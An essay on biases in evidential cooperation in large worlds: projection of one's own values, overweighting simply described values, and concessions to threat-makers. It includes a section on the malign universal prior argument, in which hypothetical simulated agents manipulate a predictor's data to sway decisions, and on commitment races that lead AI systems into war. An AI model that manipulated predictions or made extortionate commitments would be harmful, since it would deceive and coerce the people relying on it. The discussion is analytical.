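Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, gave each of 320 Stanford undergraduates one of four short stories that ended in a choice, such as whether to let a supermarket use a filmed remark in a commercial. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would take each option, then said what they would do themselves. In all four stories, students who chose an option thought it was more common than students who rejected it did. On average, students who picked the first option estimated that 66% of their peers would do the same, compared with an estimate of 49% from students who picked the second.

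Ross and colleagues define the bias in relative terms, as a difference between the estimates of people who choose differently, because some people underestimate support for their own side. In one of their stories, a class votes on whether to write term papers alone or in groups of three. Only 20% of the students surveyed preferred groups, and they expected 54% of their peers to agree with them. The other 80% expected 67% to agree, which was too low.

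They also asked 80 students to describe themselves on 34 points, from shyness to their favorite bread, and to estimate how many college students were like them. On 32 points, students who fit a description thought it more common than other students did, but only half of the 34 differences were significant even at the lenient 10% level. The results were strongest for expectations about politics and the future. For example, students who expected someone to discover extraterrestrial life by 2000 thought this view more common than students who doubted it did.

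In the last study, the experimenter asked 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". The 48 who agreed thought on average that 62% of students would agree, and the 32 who refused thought that 33% would. When 104 other students only imagined the request, the corresponding averages were 61% and 30%.

Ross and colleagues suggest that people overestimate how many others share their choice because they mostly know people like themselves, find their own choice easier to imagine, and fill in vague descriptions with details that favor it. The researchers concede that some students may have worn the sandwich board because they expected others to, in which case the estimate came before the choice.

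### How much is one's own case worth?

The psychologist Robyn Dawes replied in 1989 that the students may have been reasoning correctly. *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) explains his point with an urn of unknown contents. Someone who has drawn a blue chip should expect more blue chips than someone who has drawn nothing. Likewise, a woman who enjoys Bergman films has one more piece of evidence for their popularity than her fiancé, who doesn't enjoy them. Their estimates of that popularity differ, so at least one is wrong, but neither has reasoned incorrectly.

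Laplace's rule of succession shows how large the difference can be. Suppose there are two types of agent, and an agent has no idea what share p of the population is of her type. She treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which is called a uniform prior. She then counts herself as one member of the population picked at random. A random pick is more likely to be of her type when p is large, so she should now weight each value of p in proportion to p itself. The probability density becomes 2p, and the share she should expect is

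∫₀¹ p × 2p dp = 2/3.

An agent of the other type also estimates 2/3 for its own type, so the two estimates of any one type's share, 2/3 and 1/3, differ by 33 percentage points. The gap was 29 points in the sandwich-board study and averaged 17 in the four stories. So on average the students projected no more than would be justified for someone who knew nothing about their peers. But the students knew a good deal about their peers, so they should have given their own choice less weight.

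In the square-root model with two equally common value systems, civilizations that follow Laplace's rule each spend 80% of their resources on their own values. Each value system gets 0.671, about 5% less than the best result of 0.707. This preserves 82% of the gains from trade. If prevalence is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, projecting one's own values according to Laplace's rule is the best policy, averaging 0.745, compared with 0.707 for always splitting equally.

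The figure of 2/3 depends on dividing the population into two types. With ten types and an equally uninformative prior, an agent should expect 2/11 of the population to share her type and 1/11 to be of each other type. If the ten types are in fact equally common, acting on these estimates yields a total only about 3.5% below the best. But her evidence doesn't determine how finely to divide the population, so she could also divide it into "those who want to reduce suffering" and "everyone else", and get 2/3 again.

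The rule also gives other people's values the same weight as her own. If five people in a sample of ten, including herself, hold her values, her estimate is (5 + 1)/(10 + 2), or half. This supports Oesterheld's point that the diversity of values on Earth counts against favoring one's own. However, humans share ancestors and influence each other, so they are far from independent samples of evolved minds. For a trait nearly all humans share, such as disliking pain, all of humanity may count as little more than one observation.

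People do not seem to weigh this evidence evenly. Krueger and Clement had 122 students at Brown University say whether they agreed with each of 40 statements from a personality test, then estimate how many adults would agree. Students tended to overestimate agreement more for the statements they themselves agreed with. The average correlation was small (0.16), but neither warning students about the bias nor showing them the true percentage after each estimate reduced it significantly.

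In another of their experiments, students also saw a second person's response to each statement. They expected that person to show the bias, yet their estimates still followed their own response more than the other person's. The bias persisted even when students learned that 20 randomly chosen people had all given the same answer. Under Laplace's rule, a student's own answer should have moved the estimate by only about 4 percentage points (1/23) in that case.

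None of these experiments were about aliens, and people may project less onto beings they see as very different. Krueger and Clement describe earlier work in which people projected too much onto the general population and their own gender, but not onto groups they did not belong to. Someone who thinks of distant civilizations as outsiders might even underestimate how much they resemble her.

### Projecting goals

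An agent who projects her goals onto others overlooks possible trades. If Oesterheld's suffering-reducer assumes that all correlated agents care only about suffering, she leaves the 100 units she could produce for others out of her calculation. If art lovers likewise assume that all correlated agents care only about art, everyone ends up with what they would have had without ECL. They miss the gains from trade, but nobody sacrifices anything for a partner who gives nothing back.

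An agent may also accept that others have different goals, but interpret those goals according to her own tastes. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) reports that the effect tends to be larger for questions that leave more room for interpretation, and "beauty" and "flourishing" can be interpreted in many ways. An agent who knows that her partners value beauty, and produces what she finds beautiful, may achieve only a small fraction of what they could have achieved themselves.

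The students in the sandwich-board study also drew stronger conclusions about someone's character when that person chose differently from them. Those who refused to wear the board, for example, inferred more about someone who agreed than about someone who refused. Similarly, an agent might assume that her own values would survive reflection but regard an unfamiliar value as a quirk that its holders would lose, and so leave it out of the compromise.

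### Projecting reasoning

An agent who finds ECL convincing may assume that others will too, and so count on partners who don't exist. Laplace's rule justifies some of this projection, because her own decision counts as one observation of how agents decide. A player in the donation game who starts with a uniform prior over the share of players who cooperate should expect 2/3 of the others to cooperate if she does, and 1/3 if she doesn't. That difference of 1/3 is well above the 0.13 at which cooperation becomes worthwhile.

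After she has watched n earlier players choose, her own choice changes her estimate by only 1/(n + 3). Once she has seen five, that gap is 1/8 and she should defect, whatever those five did. Nobody has seen a distant civilization choose, so this problem doesn't arise for ECL. But the calculation still treats her as a random member of the population, and someone who has just worked through the argument for cooperating may be far from typical.

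In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes what happened when he made this assumption about his friends. He sent twenty of them a letter offering real money, with different payoffs from those in the donation game. Each friend chose C (cooperate) or D (defect), and that one choice applied to their pairings with all nineteen others. Two cooperators earned $3 each from their pairing, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each player would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

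Hofstadter hoped everyone would cooperate and expected a majority to. Instead, fourteen players defected and received $43 each, while the six who cooperated received $15 each. By his own account, nearly everyone, including the cooperators he quotes, missed the argument that rational players must all choose alike. Anyone who cooperated because they thought the others would reason as they did would have expected $57 but received $15. Defecting would have earned them $39.

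With these payoffs, cooperating would yield an expected $38 and defecting about $44 if the players' reasoning were only as similar as Laplace's rule implies. Cooperating would have the higher expected payoff only if Hofstadter's friends were much more alike in their reasoning.

One player, Scott Buresh, used his own mind as a sample. He went back and forth, and noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time. Assuming that he was typical, he predicted six or seven cooperators and calculated that defecting would pay about three times as much as cooperating. He was right on both counts, and he defected. (When Hofstadter told him that most of the others were defecting too, he was furious with them.)

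Hofstadter objects that Buresh treated the others' choices as independent of his own, although he had just predicted them by assuming that everyone thought as he did. But this assumption can give the right number of cooperators even if one person's final choice is poor evidence about anyone else's. Buresh's wavering was also a better guide to the others' choices than his decision, which alone would have led him to predict no cooperators at all. An agent who has just decided in favor of ECL risks the opposite mistake of expecting everyone to cooperate, so her earlier doubts may be better evidence about other civilizations than her conclusion is.

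Agents who project their own doubts onto others can also destroy cooperation that would have worked. In a game that Hofstadter credits to the logician Bob Wolf, twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person pushes, those who held back get nothing. Hofstadter describes a *reverberant doubt* in which a player who notices a slight temptation to push realizes that the others probably feel it too. That makes pushing more attractive, and she realizes they will have noticed this as well.

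If each of the other nineteen players has an independent 1% chance of pushing, holding back is still worth about $826 on average. Pushing becomes the better choice only when that chance exceeds about 11%, so a small initial doubt leads to collapse only if players amplify each other's doubts. ECL is less fragile than this game, because one defector does not cancel the help that the others give.

### Choosing a rule that suits one's own position

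An agent can also be wrong about which rule guides her own decisions. Gloor calls this *superrationalizing* and warns against it in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. Such an agent expects others to follow the rule she has in mind, but her behavior is evidence only about agents who follow the rule she actually uses.

He illustrates this with two invented value systems. Straightforwardists have priorities that most other cooperators share, while Complicatedists care little for the popular projects. The Straightforwardists decide not to think too hard about the compromise and simply support whatever benefits many value systems. They would do very well if everyone did this. But this crude rule appeals to them because it suits people with popular values, and the Complicatedists have no such reason to adopt it.

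The Complicatedists, who fear that the compromise will neglect them, make the same mistake in reverse. They take special care that no value system loses out, and concentrate on helping Supercomplicatedism, which has few supporters and is very hard to understand. They hope that others will be equally careful about minorities. But they are careful because they are a minority, so their behavior is weak evidence of what the Straightforwardists will do.

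Suppose half of all civilizations are Straightforwardist, and their favorite project is the popular one, worth 10 units to them for each civilization that carries it out. They expect every civilization to choose it, for an average of 10. If the Complicatedists instead pick a rule that suits their own position and work on something else, the average is 5, the same as the Straightforwardists would have got if nobody had heard of ECL.

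Agents can make this mistake even when they try to be generous. In another of Gloor's examples, the Complicatedists put all their resources into a popular project that does nothing for them, trusting that agents well placed to help Complicatedism will notice and do so. But they haven't looked for rare value systems that they might be well placed to help. If even they choose the popular project, they have little reason to expect agents who benefit from it to search more carefully.

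The same can happen with lotteries and advance commitments. Someone may resolve to help an obscure value system if she rolls five sixes in a row, a chance of 1 in 7,776. If she would back out when it happened, she never followed that rule, and she can't expect similar agents to follow it either. She might also commit to a compromise before learning who will benefit from it, as in the cake machine example. But if she commits because she suspects that she will benefit, agents who suspect they will lose out may not join her.

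To avoid this error, Gloor proposes a procedure that benefits both groups equally, in proportion to their numbers and power. An agent can check for the error by asking whether she would still choose her rule if she held the other group's values, though this check also relies on her own judgment. Gloor suspects that working on shared priorities leaves less room for self-deception than looking for comparative advantages, which would put the Complicatedists at a disadvantage.

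### Early adopters

Oesterheld includes the values of human superrational cooperators among the possible clues to what cooperators elsewhere want. But today's supporters of ECL on Earth are early adopters of an obscure idea. They found it through a few overlapping communities, where people influence each other's values as well as their views on decision theory. Although these supporters are a larger sample than one agent alone, a hundred who adopted both from the same friends provide much less evidence than a hundred independent observations.

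People with certain values may also be more drawn to the idea. Gloor suggests that people whose priorities conflict with what others are pursuing may think about cooperation more often, discover ECL sooner and be readier to act on it. Suppose two value systems are equally common among those who would accept ECL after hearing the argument, but holders of one are four times as likely to have heard it so far. That value system will make up 80% of current supporters. If civilizations everywhere gave it 80% of the weight, the other value system would do worse than without trade, as B did in the square-root model.

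If the same selection operates everywhere, early adopters on Earth may represent early adopters elsewhere quite well, but they would poorly represent older civilizations where the idea is common knowledge. Nobody knows which kind of civilization contains most of the cooperators.

### Whose estimate of the correlation?

To decide whether to cooperate, an agent must judge what others would do if she cooperated and if she didn't. On one view, these judgments are partly subjective. An agent can test her methods of reasoning against facts she can check, such as whether a theorem is true. But she takes only one of her options, so she can never check her predictions about what others would have done if she had chosen differently. Two agents could therefore agree on every checkable fact and still disagree about how strongly their decisions correlate.

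Suppose Alice considers making a commitment that she hopes will encourage Bob to cooperate. She reasons that he would react badly, so she doesn't make it. Bob reasons differently and concludes that he would have responded in kind, so he is surprised when she makes no commitment. They miss out on a good deal, and neither learns who was right because the situation they disagreed about never occurred.

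Projection makes such failures harder to foresee. In Finnveden's example of paperclips and staples, each type estimates its relative influence over the other at 0.5. If the staple-maker's estimate is 0.3 instead, the product that must exceed 1 for a deal to benefit both by their own estimates falls from 1.5 to 0.9, so no such deal exists. A paperclip-maker who assumes the staple-maker shares its estimate will expect a trade that the staple-maker has no reason to join.

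Advanced reasoners might all find that the same methods best predict checkable facts, and so agree about the results of options nobody chose. But more complex agents have more possible interactions to judge, and they test a smaller fraction of those judgments. With distant civilizations, an agent doesn't even learn what happened after the choice she did make.

### Does correlation make projection correct?

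Defenders of projection can reply that ECL concerns only agents whose decisions correlate with those of the agent doing the projecting, which excludes anyone who reasons like Hofstadter's fourteen defectors. She is then right to assume that the remaining agents decide much as she does.

This is true, but it doesn't tell her how many such agents there are or what they want. Their total number cancels out, as in Nguyen and Aldred's example, but her influence on agents with other values, relative to her influence on those who share hers, still matters. If she assumes everyone reasons as she does, she will treat the two influences as equal and may give far too much.

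Agents who reason alike might also have similar values, as Buhler's argument about shared origins implies. Suppose two value systems are equally common among all agents, but those who share an agent's values are twice as likely to be correlated with her. Then two thirds of the agents correlated with her share her values, which matches the estimate from Laplace's rule. If they are four times as likely, the correct figure is 80%.

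However, the more accurate this projection is, the less an agent can gain from cooperating, as Treutlein's example showed. If only a third of her partners have different values, the expected gain in the square-root model is about 12%, compared with 41% if half do. An agent who expects many cooperators because they resemble her must therefore also account for that resemblance when she estimates what they could offer her.

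ECL works best when an agent's partners reason as she does but have different goals. Oesterheld claims that a decision method can serve any goal, which is a reason to expect such partners. An agent who relies on this claim should assume that others share her reasoning, but not that they share her goals. The psychological evidence suggests that this would be hard to do by willpower alone, since the warning Krueger and Clement gave their students did not significantly reduce the bias.

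## Giving too much weight to values that are easy to describe

Projection leads each agent to favor her own values, so agents across a large universe make different errors. A preference for values that are easy to describe can instead lead them all to favor the same few. As the square-root model showed, a shared error can leave the neglected side worse off than it would be without any trade.

An agent with almost no evidence about distant civilizations may be tempted to think they are more likely to have goals that are easy to describe. For example, "maximize happiness" takes two words, while nobody has written down everything an ordinary person cares about.

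### How a simplicity prior works

A *simplicity prior* is a probability distribution that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. The best-known version is used in Solomonoff induction, an idealized method for predicting how a sequence of observations will continue. On the usual account, which *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* summarizes, a hypothesis whose shortest encoding is L bits (binary digits) long has a prior probability of 2⁻ᴸ.

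Each extra bit in a value system's description halves its weight. If one value system takes 20 fewer bits to describe than another, it starts with 2²⁰ (about a million) times the weight. Twenty bits is about two and a half characters of ordinary computer text.

Evidence can overcome such a prior. An observation that is twice as likely under the longer hypothesis cancels one bit of the shorter one's advantage, so twenty independent observations of that strength would cancel all twenty bits. A scientist with plenty of data can collect that many, but the weak evidence about cooperators' values that Oesterheld hopes for won't do much to change odds of a million to one.

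The advantage also depends on the language of the description. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few rules. Depending on the programming language, the shortest known program for it might take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, a range of 720 bits. The difference in description length between any two general-purpose languages is limited, but the limit can be far more than 20 bits. Changing the language could therefore turn a value system's million-fold advantage in weight into a million-fold disadvantage.

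### Short goals and common goals

The length of a goal's description tells an agent how common that goal is only if something makes agents with short goals more numerous.

Evolution doesn't seem to favor values that are easy to describe. It favored whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, which left humans with hunger, affection for relatives, curiosity, disgust and much else, and culture has added more. The resulting values take a long time to describe, but if evolution works similarly on many planets, many civilizations might hold something like them.

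A simplicity prior doesn't count against elaborate values if the agent applies it to hypotheses about the whole universe. Simple laws of physics can produce beings with elaborate values, just as a few lines of code can print a million digits of π, so a hypothesis that includes those laws need not spell out the values separately. The mistake is to apply the prior to each goal by itself.

Codeword length does track prevalence in a code that gives the shortest codewords to the most common value systems. In such a code, a value system that a quarter of cooperators hold takes 2 bits, and one that a thousandth of them hold takes about 10. But nobody can design this code without already knowing the prevalences.

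Comparing one simple value system with one complicated one also ignores how many complicated ones there are. Suppose 2²⁰ different value systems each take 20 bits more to describe than some simple goal. Each has about a millionth of the simple goal's weight, but together they have as much as it does. If most of them include, say, a dislike of premature death, that concern deserves considerable weight even under a prior that gives each system very little.

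Even if better-informed successors could watch an alien civilization, they couldn't infer its values using a simplicity prior alone either. An agent who pursues a goal competently could behave the same way as one who wants the opposite and always chooses the worst means. The two explanations are about equally long, so the successors couldn't identify what the agent wants by picking the shorter one.

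### What the error costs

Suppose there are only two value systems in the square-root model. The simple one has a true prevalence of 10% and the complicated one has 90%, but every civilization has the figures the wrong way round. The share of the achievable compromise value that remains is

(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.1² + 0.9²) = 0.18 / 0.82,

or about 22%. Each civilization spends nearly 99% of its resources on values that only a tenth of them hold. If they had never tried to cooperate, they would have achieved 91% of the best total.

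A weight of 90% corresponds to a difference in description length of only about 3.2 bits. The table shows what happens if civilizations set their weights directly from description lengths while the true prevalences stay at 10% and 90%.

| Extra bits for the complicated values | Weight on the simple values | Complicated values get | Share of the best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.707 | 78% |
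| 1 | 67% | 0.447 | 54% |
| 3 | 89% | 0.124 | 23% |
| 5 | 97% | 0.031 | 14% |
| 20 | 99.9999% | 0.000001 | 11% |

Without trade, the complicated values would get 0.9, since nine civilizations in ten hold them and would spend everything on them. Even equal weights do worse than that here. The total stops falling at about 11% because by then almost everything goes to the simple values.

A civilization with complicated values knows of one counterexample, itself, but that isn't enough to correct a strong prior toward simple values. Suppose it compares the hypothesis that 90% of civilizations hold the simple values with the hypothesis that 90% hold the complicated ones. Its own case is nine times as likely under the second. If the second is true but the civilization started with 20 bits in favor of the first, it will still favor the first by more than 100,000 to one. Its own case gets almost no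 weight under this prior, which is the opposite of projection, where an agent gives her own case too much weight.

### Values that come readily to mind

An agent can make this error without a formal prior. People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Value systems with a name and a one-sentence summary are easy to think of.

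Gloor's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk lists "degree of being known" as one way cooperators' positions differ. He presumes that many agents know and understand simple, elegant value systems such as versions of utilitarianism, while few understand parochial ones. This could be true throughout the universe, and agents everywhere would then tend to overlook the same kinds of values.

Knowing a value system well is a good reason to spend more on it, but not a reason to think it more common. As before, if two value systems are equally common but an agent can serve the obscure one only a fifth as effectively as the familiar one, she should give the obscure one about 4% of her resources. If she also thinks the familiar one is four times as common because it comes to mind more easily, she penalizes the other twice for being obscure and gives it only 0.25%.

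Trade can leave an obscure value system worse off even if nobody misjudges how common it is. Suppose half of all civilizations hold A, which everyone understands, and half hold B, which only its own holders and a tenth of A's holders have thought about. Everyone who knows both splits their resources equally between them, and the rest spend everything on A. Then A gets 0.839 and B gets 0.389, which is 22% less than B would get without trade. B loses because its holders spend half their resources on A, while most of A's holders don't know how to benefit B in return.

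### Values that are easy to benefit

Gloor also lists "benefitability", which is how easy it is to create value for a given value system. This varies because of the structure of the values or because of facts about the world. For example, making more paperclips takes wire and a machine, while creating a just society takes the cooperation of everyone in it, and the people working towards it may disagree about whether they have achieved it.

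It makes sense to favor a project because it is easy, up to a point. Suppose again that A and B are equally common, but that a share x of a civilization's resources produces 3√x units for A and only √x for B. Maximizing the plain sum gives 90% of the resources to A and 10% to B. A then gets 2.85, compared with 1.5 without trade, but B falls from 0.5 to 0.316, so B's holders would do better not to trade.

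Variance normalization and Gloor's further adjustment for equal gains are both meant to prevent this. In this example, tripling B's weight leads to an equal split of resources, and both sides get 41% more than they would without trade.

The factor of 3 may also arise because simple values are easier to measure. They often come with something to count, such as hours of pleasure, so an agent can see how much she has achieved, while beauty and justice have no agreed unit. If she chooses projects by their measurable results, she will favor simple values even if she knows exactly how common each value is.

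### Agents inside the simple hypotheses

The error described so far is unintentional, but in 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that someone might try to cause it. His argument concerns the *universal prior*, another name for the prior in Solomonoff induction. Xu later set out the argument at length.

The universal prior gives weight to every program that reproduces the observations so far, and it ignores how long a program takes to run. A very short program can therefore simulate an entire universe. Intelligent life might evolve there, discover that its physics is simple, and infer that events in its universe influence the predictions of anyone who uses the prior. It could work out where a short program would probably read data from its universe. It could then make the data there match what some other civilization observes, and change it when that civilization is about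 to make an important decision.

Xu guesses that specifying a universe with such inhabitants might take between 10 and 1,000 bytes. The observations surrounding an important decision would contain at least a million bytes of information, so specifying the universe adds little by comparison. The inhabitants could also focus on civilizations whose version of the prior makes the inhabitants' universe especially simple.

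Xu discusses Christiano's suggestion that a desperate humanity might use the universal prior to construct a utility function and let that function control the entire future. Xu thinks this function would probably represent the values of some simulated universe. An agent who used the prior to find out what her cooperators want would run a similar risk. She could overweight even complex values, because only the universe that produced them must have a short description. As with a threat, those values would get extra weight because the universe's inhabitants tried to influence her, not because there were many of them.

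One objection is that manipulators with different goals would cancel each other out. Xu replies that a universe's weight falls exponentially with its complexity, so one simple universe could dominate any given version of the prior, and that few universes may contain manipulators who care about the same decision. Another objection is that simulating other civilizations takes a lot of resources. Xu answers that the resources needed are largely fixed, while the influence could extend to many universes.

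Critics also doubt that the inhabitants could know which of their acts affect the program's output, since nothing they observe would reveal this. Christiano answers that they could try many possibilities with few resources. If they had only a 1% chance of trying, their weight in the prior would fall by less than 7 bits.

*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a 2024 forum post whose author says the argument never made sense to them, raises a more technical doubt. No computer program can calculate the universal prior exactly. Since the inhabitants live inside a program, they can reason only about some computable substitute. A commenter on the post says one would then have to show that influencing the substitute also influences the real prior.

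Given enough data, Solomonoff induction is also guaranteed to predict about as well as any computable method in any computable world, so a program that keeps making false predictions loses its weight. This guarantee can fail when the world reacts to the predictions, as it does when someone acts on them. It is even less help to an agent estimating the values of distant civilizations, because she will never receive the data that would show her estimate is false.

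Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, came to take that argument more seriously. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it is running on a computer inside the world it observes. It therefore assigns a low probability to its data coming from a robot's sensors rather than the inside of a star, and a simulator who cares about decision-makers would explain why they do. But Wyeth notes that the manipulators' universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly, and have a great deal of computing power, and that its inhabitants must care strongly about influencing other universes. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

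A person who finds short goals more plausible doesn't consult these programs, so the manipulation argument gives her little extra reason to worry. The argument matters more for the plan of leaving the compromise to superintelligent successors, who might use something closer to the universal prior. Choosing a different prior may not protect them, since *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* argues that a more general argument works without Solomonoff induction.

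### Simple values as a meeting point

The case for favoring simple values is stronger if they help agents coordinate. Civilizations that cannot communicate might never guess each other's complicated values, but each might think of reducing suffering and expect the others to think of it too. Simple values could then be focal points, as Treutlein hopes the Nash bargaining solution is.

This works only if the civilizations find the same values simple, which is doubtful because description length depends so much on language. The holders of complicated values must also gain from it. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common value systems, each so peculiar that outsiders can't serve it, and returns are linear. The holders of each place a share s of their concern on reducing suffering anywhere and the rest on their own peculiar goal. If all civilizations choose alike, working on suffering is better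 for everyone when s exceeds about 0.1%. But holders of a value system for which s is zero gain nothing from the arrangement and have no reason to join.

Gloor's Straightforwardists made a similar mistake when they settled for the most salient projects because these suited them. A utilitarian who finds it obvious that everyone should coordinate on utilitarianism can't expect people with other values to find it equally obvious. Agents could instead coordinate on a simple rule for combining values, such as equal gains for everyone, which doesn't require the values to be simple. They also have less need for a focal point when their utility functions add up across places.

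### Are simple values common among designed minds?

Simple values might also deserve a high weight because they really are common. An engineer may give an artificial mind a goal short enough to write down, and such minds could copy themselves in enormous numbers. Evolved beings might then be a small minority of the universe's agents.

Let d be the share of correlated cooperators who are designed minds, and suppose that a fraction f of those minds and a fraction e of evolved ones hold a particular simple value system. Its prevalence is

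d × f + (1 − d) × e.

If half of the cooperators are designed (d = 50%), a fifth of those hold the value system (f = 20%), and no evolved ones do, its prevalence is 10%. Without any evolved supporters, its prevalence reaches 90% if d and f are both about 95%.

The value of f is doubtful even if designers prefer short goals. There are many short goals, and minds that want to make paperclips don't make the goal of making staples any more common. If 90% of all cooperators have simple values but are split evenly among 1,000 of them, each value has a prevalence of 0.09%. Designers might also try to pass on their own complicated values, or train minds in a way that gives them goals nobody wrote down.

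Finally, d includes only minds whose decisions correlate with the agent's own. If Buhler is right that correlation comes mostly from shared origins, a paperclip-making machine built on a distant planet is unlikely to be a human's partner in cooperation, however many copies exist.

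## Giving too much weight to threat-makers

The simulators in Christiano's argument would gain influence over a decision by working to sway it, no matter how few they were. A *threat-maker* seeks influence more crudely, by committing to harm others' values unless they make concessions. If an agent gives in to threat-makers, real or imagined, she gives their values more weight than their prevalence justifies.

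### How a threat changes the split

In Nash's bargaining solution, each side's share depends on the *disagreement point*, which is what each would get without a deal. Suppose A and B can divide one unit of value. If A would get x and B would get y without a deal, and A's share of the unit is a, the Nash solution maximizes

(a − x) × (1 − a − y).

The two factors have a fixed sum, so their product is largest when they are equal. Each side therefore gets its disagreement payoff plus half of what the deal adds, which makes A's share

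a = (1 + x − y) / 2.

| Situation | A without a deal | B without a deal | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threats | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B threatens A | −0.4 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| B threatens A, at a cost to itself | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Both threaten | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B has a good alternative to a deal | 0 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

B's threat raises B's share whenever carrying it out would hurt A more than it would hurt B. If A gives in, B never has to do any harm. When both sides threaten, the split returns to equal shares, but a failed deal now leaves each at −0.4 instead of 0.

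Threat-makers can also get too much weight in a compromise utility function. In the square-root model with two equally common value systems, A and B each get 0.5 without trade, and the Nash solution gives each of them 0.707. Suppose B's holders could, with little loss to themselves, do enough damage to lower A's disagreement point to −0.3. The Nash solution then gives A 0.457 and B 0.889, which corresponds to weights of 34% and 66%. Civilizations would treat B as about twice as common as A, and A would get less than the 0.5 it gets without trade.

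Treutlein examines Nash's *threat point*, where each player chooses its disagreement action to improve its share of the eventual deal. In one of his examples, two players get 3 each if both act selfishly and 4 each if both cooperate. Player 2 also has a destructive option, which gives it 2 whatever player 1 does and leaves player 1 with −3 or −4. Measured from the threat point, the Nash solution gives 4.75 to player 2 and only 2.5 to player 1, which is less than player 1 would get if both acted selfishly. Treutlein proves that this outcome is a dependency equilibrium, so that test of rationality doesn't rule out extortion.

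If threats count, the compromise shifts away from those who have a lot to fear, so values that others can easily damage lose the most. A civilization that only wants paperclips can't end up with fewer than none, but one that wants to reduce suffering can always end up with more of it.

This can happen even if nobody makes a threat. A suffering-reducer who practises ECL can't tell which of her partners are threat-makers, so any concession she makes to them also goes to everyone else. Suppose 10% of her partners would hold her to the second row of the table and the rest would accept an equal split. Conceding 0.7 to all of them leaves her with 0.3. Holding out for half gets her 0.5 from the peaceful partners and −0.4 from the others, an average of 0.41. Even if her policy doesn't affect how many of her partners are threat-makers, conceding is better only if more than 22% of them are.

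### Threats between civilizations that never meet

A threat is pointless unless it can change what the victim does. Without signals between them, the threat-maker must predict how the victim would respond and act on that prediction, and the victim must work out that the threat exists. This can happen in conditional acausal trade, where each side models the other, but not in plain ECL, where nobody models a particular partner.

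Distant artists might resolve to create suffering unless suffering-reducers elsewhere build them galleries. If the suffering-reducers have never modeled these artists, the threat can't influence them. If the artists haven't modeled the suffering-reducers either, they don't know whether to carry it out. The threat is then just a decision to harm other people's values, and under ECL that decision is evidence that correlated agents are harming the artists' values too.

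Threats might still affect ECL indirectly. If civilizations separately settle on the Nash solution because it is a focal point, they also need a disagreement point, and Nash derived one, the threat point, from a separate set of axioms. Agents who have never threatened anyone could therefore adopt extorted terms because those terms seem mathematically special. Treutlein acknowledges this but thinks threats should matter even less in ECL than in ordinary bargaining. The threat point assumes that players can commit to acts they would rather not carry out, which humans often can't do credibly. He also finds it reasonable that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion.

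The protection ECL offers could be temporary. If an agent leaves the compromise to superintelligent successors, those successors and distant threat-makers may be able to model each other.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents who judge acts purely by their expected consequences will want to make commitments as early as possible, sometimes with disastrous results. Such agents ignore how a situation arose. They give in to a credible threat whenever they expect resisting to be worse, and they make threats whenever the victim is likely to give in.

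The standard example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other must then swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash. Waiting is risky because the other driver may commit first, so each has a reason to commit before thinking it through.

"First" here refers to what each agent has learned about the other when it commits, not to clock time. Two civilizations could therefore race to commit first without ever meeting, if each reasons about the other. Neither needs to be malicious. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but use different bargaining solutions to decide what counts as bullying. When they meet, each sees the other's reasonable demand as an outrage, and their commitments lead them into all-out war.

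Nguyen has remarked that commitment races don't seem to make much sense for ECL alone. This is probably because agents can race only if they learn about each other. In conditional trade, an agent wants to know a lot about its partner and check that the partner is cooperating, whereas an agent practising ECL doesn't need to check. Nguyen's thoughts were tentative, and he wasn't sure how big the difference is. ECL also involves some recursive reasoning, since an agent has to ask whether her decision still correlates with her partner's once she takes the correlation into account.

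If learning about the other side makes an agent vulnerable, the agent could try to protect itself by committing before it learns anything. A 2025 forum post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, proposed this for artificial superintelligence (ASI). Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw. The post now claims only that if both sides race and their commitments overlap slightly, its solution can keep the overlap from escalating into disaster.

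### Paying, refusing and misjudging

The earlier figure of 22% treated the number of threat-makers as fixed, but a policy of paying gives others a reason to threaten. Suppose B can have an equal split without a threat, or demand 0.7 under a threat that costs 0.1 to carry out. If A pays with probability p, the threat earns B an average of

0.7p − 0.1(1 − p),

which is more than 0.5 only if p exceeds 75%. If A always pays, everyone who can predict this has a reason to threaten her. If she pays less often than 75% of the time, a threat-maker who predicts her correctly does better to accept half. Refusing is also evidence that similar agents refuse, which makes threats less profitable throughout the population.

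This deters only agents who make good predictions. Some threat-makers might misjudge A, or commit to the threat before considering her response. When she refuses them, she ends up at −0.4.

An agent who refuses threats can also mistake a fair bargainer for a threat-maker. In the last row of the table, B asks for 0.6 because it could get 0.2 by itself. If A mistakes this for extortion and refuses, she gets 0 instead of 0.4 and B gets 0.2 instead of 0.6, a combined loss of 0.8.

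Whether a demand is extortion depends on what would have happened by default, which may be unclear. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players who all act selfishly get 5, 5 and 15, because the first two happen to benefit the third while pursuing their own goals. If the first two cooperate with each other, they get 8 each, but the third gets only 5. The third player might feel threatened, though the others are only making a trade that benefits them. Treutlein suggests a disagreement point that allows such trades but excludes threats. Each player would assume that the others may form any coalition and choose any efficient compromise within it, but that nobody will waste value just to hurt someone.

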